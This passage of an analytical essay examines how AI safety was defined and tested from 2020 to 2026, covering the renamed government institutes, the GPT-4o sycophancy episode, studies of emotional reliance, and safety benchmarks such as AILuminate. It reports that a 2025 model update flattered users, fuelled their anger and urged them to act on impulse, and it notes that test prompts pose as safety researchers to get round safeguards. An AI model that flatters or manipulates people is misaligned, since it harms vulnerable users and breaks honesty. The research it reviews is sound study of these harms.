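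Even the wider definitions have limits. Google DeepMind's definition concerns misuse, so it applies only when somebody sets out to manipulate. Nobody does so when a chatbot flatters a man into a false belief because flattery keeps him talking. The definition also requires a high-stakes context, and his private life may not count as one.

### Safety institutes change their names

The British and American governments announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes' staff test advanced models, often before release, which made the new definition of safety part of government work.

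In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A single fraud harms far fewer people than a pandemic, so the government was not choosing harms by the number of victims alone. It kept harms that police and security services already deal with. Discrimination is also illegal in Britain, but a separate equality regulator handles it.

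In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Three months earlier, according to Wired, its parent agency had sent research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

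The two governments therefore treated bias differently. Britain put it outside the institute's work. The American government kept the word but used it to mean political slant rather than worse treatment of women or minorities. In September 2025 the renamed American centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. Like discrimination, this kind of bias appears only over many replies, so the difficulty of measuring patterns does not explain why discrimination was left off the American agenda.

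### Who chose these dangers

Gusfield's idea of ownership applies here because a fairly small number of people had spent years developing an account of what was dangerous about AI before governments asked for one. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how these people became what it calls an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's roots include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

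The researchers examined four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began in 2022 by looking at grants from the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund closed after his company went bankrupt later that year, but the community kept growing.

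The four activities reinforce one another. A computer science student might join a campus group, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and find a job through 80,000 Hours, a career service with ties to effective altruism. The service favoured problems that were important, tractable and neglected. For years it could call AI safety neglected, but Ahmed argues that this is no longer true because so much money now goes into it. Members of the community also publish on forums without waiting for peer review, which lets an idea spread quickly among people who already share its assumptions. Members who go on to work in companies, universities and policy organisations can bring the same ideas to all three.

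The study gives a believable account of how one set of dangers gained influence. It aimed to describe this community in depth, not to compare it closely with researchers who study bias and discrimination. Those researchers may be insular too, since Roytburg and Miller found that both camps mostly write papers with their own members. Views within the safety community also vary. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with safety experts. Many feared a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the experts disagreed more than the interviewers had expected. A belief may also be correct even if it spread through campus groups and rich donors.

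Ahmed has made a more direct objection to the list. In the podcast she said that instructions for biological weapons had been on the internet since its beginning, and that building one would still require a laboratory and materials. She added that policymakers' time is limited and that the attention to bioweapons had taken energy from more ordinary regulation. Her second point matches what Hilgartner and Bosk wrote about competition between problems. Her first is weaker against the current thresholds, which concern practical expertise rather than access to a recipe. An old web page cannot answer a team's questions about why its last experiment failed. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers a model that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists and help a well-funded team cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

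The companies' public writing shows a different side of ownership. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 relevant results for each company, finishing in July 2025. They then coded the documents for what the companies discussed and how they discussed it.

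In these documents, the companies treat bias, misinformation and toxic text as safety problems, along with bioweapons and AI that deceives its developers. They use the narrow list to decide on releases, but what they call safety in public is broader. A reader who learns from a blog post that a developer takes bias seriously could easily assume that bias can hold up a release.

De and colleagues also found that the companies describe responsibility as shared with users, governments and civil society, and seldom make clear who would face consequences if a model did harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible. Both companies supported some outside oversight, and Google wrote that leaving the most transformative uses of AI to companies alone would be undemocratic. The researchers conclude that the companies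 present themselves as the natural stewards of safety while limiting outside control.

De and colleagues' reading is plausible, but their method cannot test motives. A company might ask for narrow rules because it wants to avoid costs or because it expects broad ones to fail, and it would write much the same sentence either way. The sample includes no internal documents, and without another industry for comparison, it cannot show whether AI companies are unusually vague about accountability. De and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is interpretive and does not generalise.

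### The case for a short list

Defenders of the short list point out that some failures leave no chance to learn. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that a 99.9% success rate may be excellent in ordinary AI research, but that some failures are so severe that even a 0.1% failure rate is too high. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie argues that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse, but does not propose the aviation target for AI because nobody has the accident statistics to support it.

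This is a good reason to test whether a model helps people build weapons before releasing it. If a developer discovers that its model marks down women's job applications, it can retrain the model, and an employer can reconsider the applicants. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot get every copy back if it later discovers that they help people build a pathogen. The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave discrimination out of testing, because someone has to discover the bias before anyone can correct it. Navaie also uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI and reserves the strictest standard for part of it, so a field can accept the argument about evidence and keep the wider meaning of safety.

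The demand for measurable triggers also has a practical basis. Companies must decide by a certain date whether to release a model, and a company that has promised to prevent every social harm can always claim to be making progress. A threshold at least lets outsiders ask whether the model crossed it and whether the safeguards were ready. But companies are not consistent about measurability. They accept thresholds as hard to measure as a "dramatic acceleration" of research because the possible consequences worry them. Disparities between groups are often easier to measure, but it is hard to agree on how large a disparity should stop a release and who should decide.

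Existing laws also cover other harms. Courts can hear a discrimination claim and data protection authorities can investigate a leak, but no comparable system existed for a model that helps to build a weapon. A short framework can fill this gap without duplicating those laws. Leaving other harms to existing law works best where an employer or a bank uses the model and is legally responsible for the result. It works less well where the law applies only after the damage and the victim cannot see the pattern of harm, or where a company relies on its usage policy. Such a policy restricts what customers may do with the model, so it does little about harm that the model causes to a customer who follows the rules.

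## Emotional dependence becomes a safety category, 2023 to 2026

Confiding in a chatbot every evening breaks no usage policy, and companies that sell companion apps want users to come back the next day. These apps, of which Replika is one of the best known, offer a chatbot as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises early research on Replika users. Many said the bot gave them friendship and emotional support, but some became strongly dependent on it, and some felt intense loss when the company changed it. Another study of companion chatbots described "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but also scored higher on problematic use.

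In 2024 a 14-year-old American boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a persona on Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links the case to overreliance or misleadingly human-like design. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, which brought a general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT, into the dispute.

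OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT had urged the boy more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had evaded its safeguards, which violated its terms of use. Character.AI agreed to settle the earlier case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its chatbot had caused the death.

### An update that flattered its users

Between the two lawsuits, on 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried too hard to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

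OpenAI had trained the update on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Like the crowdworkers who had judged "harmless" replies, users rated a reply when they read it rather than after trying its advice. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

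OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, though that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so they revealed little about the risks to a lonely person asking for comfort.

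OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called that decision wrong. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a score. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published after GPT-5 launched that August, OpenAI reported progress in reducing unhealthy reliance but said its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced that ChatGPT would start passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models.

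### Emotional reliance gets a score

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for its future models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes emotional reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company also estimated how often signs of it appeared, and scored its model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas.

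| Signs in conversations | Weekly users | Messages | Acceptable replies, August model | Acceptable replies, October model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so a share of 0.15% is more than 600,000 people. The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that a detector that catches most cases of something rare will also flag many people wrongly. Suppose that 150 users in 100,000 are dependent, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about one flag in eight will be right.

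In the test, a language model checks whether each reply from the model being tested breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary conversations.

On this test, unacceptable replies fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of about 95%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found only 42% fewer undesired replies. The two comparisons use different baselines, but the clinicians' figure is a reason to treat the test result with caution, because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its progress.

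In OpenAI's sample of a good answer, the model tells a user who prefers AI to people that it wants to add to human company, not replace it. The grader would pass this reply even if the user liked it so much that he stayed for another hour, because it assesses only what the model wrote. The score is therefore an indirect measure of harm, like the pain thresholds for robot arms.

### A month with ChatGPT

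*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that followed 981 adults to see how using a chatbot affected them. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three tasks (discussing personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

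On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. These changes are weak evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because every group used it and the holidays or the season could have caused both.

Comparisons between the conditions are more informative. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used a voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but also less dependent, which conflicts with the assumption that intimate talk breeds dependence. However, people with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.4. If the voice led to the extra use, comparing people with equal time removes part of its effect.

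*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported that the trial participants who used ChatGPT longest were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. The researchers did not assign the amount of use beyond a minimum, so loneliness may have led to the long conversations rather than resulted from them. Also, only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial.

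Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as pet names or requests for support, and received 4,076 survey replies. They then looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never showed a given sign, but the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over 981 paid volunteers could easily fail to show a harm that affects so few people.

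The findings also depend on what is measured. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, returned to the same trial to examine whether participants would rather discuss personal matters with AI or with people. Daily conversations shifted their preference towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Personal topics had therefore lowered the dependence score while making participants less likely to prefer a human listener.

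### Warmth and flattery as doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's warmth directly. Several of them worked at Britain's AI Security Institute. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal state towards a trait, in this case behaving as if it wanted a relationship:

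steered state = original state + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ is the dose, which ranges from −1 (a cold, formal model) to +1 (a very warm one). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But over the whole month, people with warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Attachment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and the researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at 0.28.

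About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. Warm versions caused this pattern in roughly one additional person for every 23 who used them. These are early signs in a general population, not diagnoses. The result still helps explain the GPT-4o episode, because a developer that trains on first impressions will overestimate how much people will like a warm model later.

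Flattering chatbots can also make people less satisfied with their real social contact. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Three groups discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group used no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best.

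### Two weeks without AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed closely engaged with their chatbots saw less of other people in person and had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and the second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so it cannot establish which came first. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from friends before turning to a chatbot.

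In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty services. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness remained. Mood and wider wellbeing did not change.

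Few of these people used AI as a companion. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. The participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have taken the fortnight as a reason to see friends. They had also all agreed to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

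### Relief, romance and the charge of overdiagnosis

Other trials found benefits or no overall effect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion chatbot over a week and, on average, felt less lonely after a conversation than just before it. Loneliness also declined in the control group, perhaps because daily check-ins from researchers felt caring. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports small improvements in loneliness and belonging among students who used an app designed for wellbeing. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups showed no overall difference in social health or relationships.

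These results conflict less than they seem to, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making anyone less lonely a month later. An app designed to improve wellbeing may also do better than one designed to be liked. Guingrich and Graziano's comparison with word games is a stricter test than a survey taken before and after a chat. The null results are still evidence against the claim that companion chatbots harm the average user within a few weeks.

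There is also evidence for the view that researchers and companies are treating ordinary attachment as an illness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the Replika trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Nobody calls for safety tests on word games. The dependence scale in the MIT and OpenAI trial measures distress at separation and a feeling of need, and someone who misses a good friend would score on both. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said their AI partners understood and supported them, and some relied on them between therapy sessions.

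In the same interviews, however, one man said he had stopped both his medication and his therapy because his companion helped with his stress. He may have recovered, or he may have lost treatment he needed, and his satisfaction alone is not enough to tell which. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), who had nobody else to turn to, felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI". That person may have used the chatbot because they were isolated, and taking it away could have made things worse.

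OpenAI's definition partly answers the objection, because it requires attachment to come at the expense of something else in a person's life, but it is hard to apply consistently. The clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If they had approved half the replies, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance would be between 0.42 and 0.54, close to the 0.49 for DeepMind's toxicity raters. Emotional reliance is therefore about as open to dispute as toxicity was when developers began training models to avoid it.

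### Why dependence got in, and what stayed out

BS 8611, the British guide to robot ethics, listed addiction as a hazard in 2016, but that did not make it a safety problem. By 2025, the harm had been linked to deaths that had identifiable victims, dates and grieving families, unlike a gradual loss of friends. Parents had sued, asking a court to decide who was answerable. Journalists had reported on the flattering update within days. OpenAI's engineers also had a proxy they could score, and they already knew how to retrain the model as a remedy. The company has not said that the lawsuits caused its decision, and its research on reliance began before the suit against it. But that research stayed outside the release process until after the GPT-4o episode.

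The new category covers only part of the harm. OpenAI added it to its baseline tests but not to its Preparedness Framework, and it applies only to conversations in which a user shows attachment. It therefore misses someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet when she would once have asked a colleague. Every reply may be excellent, but she and the colleague have still lost a conversation, and the data do not include the colleague. The flattered users in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial present a similar difficulty because they were disappointed with their friends, not with the chatbot.

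### What the law counts

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines these chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include a general assistant. Most of its requirements address dangers other than emotional dependence. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell people they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and take steps to keep sexual material from children. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night will never see the reminder. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

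China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules for human-like AI services, which it published for comment in December 2025. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene when someone showed signs of addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also prohibit providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact. This prohibition comes closer than the Californian law to protecting users' other relationships, but it would not cover the displacement that Zhao and colleagues found, because nobody had designed the service to cause it. Checking every user for dependence would also require companies to monitor very private conversations.

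Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

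The states' main claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so they need evidence that the product was less safe than the company said, but they do not need a legal definition of emotional dependence. The states could cite OpenAI's published figures on reliance and suicidal intent to show that the company knew of the danger, while OpenAI could cite them to show how rare the danger was and how much its product's replies had improved.

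## Which tests were built, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI classified emotional reliance as a safety matter, then added it to the baseline tests for new models. If tests are usually made this way, a field that defines safety narrowly will end up with narrow tests. Silva and Serena Oduro think this has happened with language models. They write that the largest developers' safety frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that these evaluations then influence which research gets funded. But a field's list of dangers can also resemble its tests because both cover what is easy to measure.

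### What conference papers measure

In November 2026 Silva and Oduro published an analysis of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers because a keyword search cannot distinguish social bias from statistical bias. The model first used each title and abstract to place the paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, the reliability of ordinary models, or everything else. It kept doubtful cases, and 8,374 candidates remained. A related model then reread the candidates with longer instructions and discarded those in which ethics or safety was a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded each remaining paper's methods, evidence and mentions of harm.

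Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

| What the papers do | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

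To check the labels, the researchers had a model from another developer recode samples of the papers. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 on which papers to keep in the first stage and 0.70 on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. It was only 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper, although the two models gave the same answer 85% of the time. One of the researchers then judged the disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96 of 131 cases.

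The definitions explain part of the contrast in the table. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow meaning of safety found in developers' frameworks, so most research on social bias went into the ethics class. They also did not count generic "harmful content" or catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people, so a paper on how to stop a model from explaining nerve gas might not count. Because the models were given just titles and abstracts, they missed victims mentioned only later in a paper.

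The researchers anticipated the problem and looked at wording separately from class. Of 254 papers about race, only three described racial harm in safety terms. The rest include studies of toxicity filters that work against speakers of African American English, a harm caused by a safety measure. The count of three is better evidence of a boundary than the 11.3% figure because it does not depend on how papers were classified.

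Developers' frameworks may not have drawn that boundary. Chemical and biological weapons are at the top of every framework, yet only one of the 2,182 safety papers was mainly about biological risk. Adding papers on dangerous-capability tests, deception by models and methods for controlling models brings the total to 28. Nearly three-quarters of all the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (trying to make a model fail) or training models to behave as intended. A researcher can do all three with a model and enough computing power.

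The timing doesn't fit well either, since the first framework appeared only in September 2023. In 2020 to 2022, 10.6% of safety papers mentioned harm to people, compared with 11.3% in 2023 to 2025. The earlier figure comes from only about 160 papers, but it suggests the research was already narrow before the frameworks appeared.

The corpus leaves out industry reports, preprints and the special conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers publish many new tests. Companies and government institutes also do much of the testing for weapons and cyberattack. The figure of 28 papers therefore understates that work, and the analysis reflects academic habits better than it reflects the full range of tests.

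### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller had looked at authors instead of methods. They took 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and linked people who had written together. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between authors in the same category. Chains of five or fewer coauthorship links connected 16.9% of possible safety-ethics author pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the labels at random.

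They also stress that the connection between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration is normal for co-authorship networks. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields, so the two camps don't seem to be closed.

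Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. The classifications matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but for only 27% of those they had called safety. Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety includes work on robustness and uncertainty that the later study classed as reliability or general machine learning. Estimates of the size of safety research therefore depend on the definition used.

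### Counting the tests

DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy already listed discrimination, misplaced trust and environmental damage among the risks of language models. Two years later Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, asked what anyone was testing. They sort evaluations into three layers, which misinformation can illustrate:

- Capability: does the system make factual errors?
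- Human interaction: do people who use it believe the errors?
- Systemic impact: does public trust in shared sources of information decline?

Most of the evaluations they found were in the first layer, and few were in the other two. A broad list of harms from the same laboratory was already available, but broad testing had not followed. Listing a harm is therefore not enough to get it tested. Because no one was required to follow the list, this doesn't rule out that definitions have an effect.

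In a later, less encouraging review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks, which are tests with a standard procedure and a score. Of these, 170 looked only for risks that the designers had specified in advance, 33 searched for new ways to trigger a familiar risk, and seven went further. About 68% judged only a single exchange, and about 79% relied on pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished minor harms from severe ones, so most give a rude joke the same weight as a bomb recipe. Car engineers, by contrast, have to score severity separately when they rate a steering fault.

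Yu and colleagues defined safety broadly, as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so tests for bias qualified. Many of those tests have the same format as the others, with single, fixed prompts and a yes-or-no verdict. A definition can explain why a benchmark is about bias or weapons, but not why both kinds share this format. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Some of the others may have followed one without mentioning it, but the count is weak evidence that official definitions guide the people who write tests.

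*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks for AI systems that act through software tools reach contradictory conclusions. This is because they differ in which risks they test and how they score them. The paper rates the benchmarks' coverage of unsafe tool use as high and of direct misuse as moderate.

### How AILuminate turns a hazard into a grade

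The link between definition and test is easiest to follow in AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics that began with speed tests for AI systems. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the first full version. It has twelve hazard categories, in three groups:

- physical dangers: violence, suicide and self-harm, sexual offences, the sexual exploitation of children, and weapons that kill indiscriminately
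- other harms: hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, breaches of copyright and similar rights, and crimes without violence
- harms that depend on the setting: pornographic content, and specialised advice about health, money, law or elections

A category becomes a grade in four steps.

1. A working group writes a rule. For suicide and self-harm, a reply may give information about the subject but may not enable, encourage or endorse intentional self-injury.
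2. Contractors write 1,000 prompts for each hazard, or 12,000 in all, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. Some imitate a person who asks outright. Others imitate someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.
3. The chatbot answers each prompt, and a panel of language models marks each answer as violating the rule or not.
4. The percentage of violating answers determines one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

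A grade of Excellent requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less, which is at most 12 violations in 12,000 answers. The other grades depend on a reference rate, taken from the worse of the two best-scoring small open-weight models. If the reference rate is 2%, or 240 violations, a chatbot with 120 violations, half the reference number, gets Very Good. One with 300 gets Good, one with 480 gets Fair, and one with 720 or more gets Poor. Robotaxi companies compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, but these grades compare chatbots with other models, so Good means only that a chatbot does about as well as the reference models.

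The rule for specialised advice shows how much a definition can change when it is turned into a test. Human raters must check only whether the advice comes with a warning that it may be unreliable, not whether it is true. A chatbot therefore passes if it gives a dangerous drug dose but suggests seeing a doctor, and fails if it gives the correct dose with no warning. MLCommons chose this rule because raters can spot a disclaimer far more easily than they can check a dose, but a hospital could badly misread the resulting grade.

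In AILuminate the definition determines the test, because a hazard without a rule has no prompts and no grade. The first version leaves out bias, inaccurate medical advice and the cumulative effects of repeated conversations. It also leaves out environmental impact, which Ghosh and colleagues put among the "untestable" hazards. That word suggests that tests also influenced the definition, since the working group had them in mind when it drew up the list.

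### Three thousand messages

A failure rate that looks tiny in a table can still matter to someone who uses a chatbot every day. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is faulty, and that the faults are independent of one another. The chance of at least one faulty reply in n messages is:

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

Someone who sends 30 messages a day reaches 3,000 in 100 days, when P is about 95%. In practice, faults probably cluster around certain subjects, so many people would see none and a few would see many.

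The rate of 0.1% is also the limit for AILuminate's top grade, but there it applies to prompts written to provoke a bad answer, which ordinary users seldom send. If one message in 100 touches on a hazard, the same person sends 30 risky messages in 100 days, and the chance of getting at least one faulty reply falls to about 3%. Among a million such users, about 30,000 would still get one.

Yu and colleagues propose a similar correction, which multiplies the share of prompts a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 98% of self-harm prompts and 85% of sexual ones in a published test. In a public collection of real chats, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and about 6% were sexual. The formula gives roughly one unrefused query in 100,000 for self-harm and nine in 1,000 for sexual content. The paper reports a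 lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own formula. The rate for sexual content is about 800 times the rate for self-harm, but the formula leaves out severity, so self-harm may still be the greater risk.

They add severity in a demonstration on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below a good standard of care 12.5% of the time, so a benchmark that reported only the failure rate would have scored them equally. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The inputs are rough, and the researchers present the result as an illustration.

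AILuminate grades each hazard separately on 1,000 prompts, which is too few to show that a chatbot's violation rate is below 0.1%, the limit for a grade of Excellent. Even if the chatbot answers all 1,000 without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 0.3%. The automatic judges also make errors, and are more likely to flag a safe answer than to miss a violation. If they wrongly flagged even 1% of safe answers, a chatbot that committed no violations would have a measured rate of 1%, ten times the limit for Excellent.

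All of these calculations assume that at least one reply is faulty. Suppose instead that all 3,000 replies are accurate, kind and within the rules, but the user stops seeing her friends over the same 100 days. The fault rate is zero, so P is zero however many messages she sends, and more prompts or better judges would not change the result. A tester would have to measure something about the user herself, such as how often she goes out, as the month-long chatbot trials did.

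### Incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues started from reported harm and worked back to its causes. Their October 2026 study covers 1,331 incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. Most came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest from two other public databases. Two researchers coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. For each incident they recorded the harm to the child, any wider harm, and the one failure closest to the harm.

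The largest group of harms, with 475 incidents, concerned how AI systems depicted children. It includes 316 cases of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. Psychological harm followed with 409, then loss of autonomy with 135 and physical harm with 85. The failures were mostly outside the model:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
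| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In one case, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards aimed at its users could not protect them. In another, an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A test of the detector might have measured how often it made such mistakes, but the harm also depended on no one at the school checking the alarm before the police acted.

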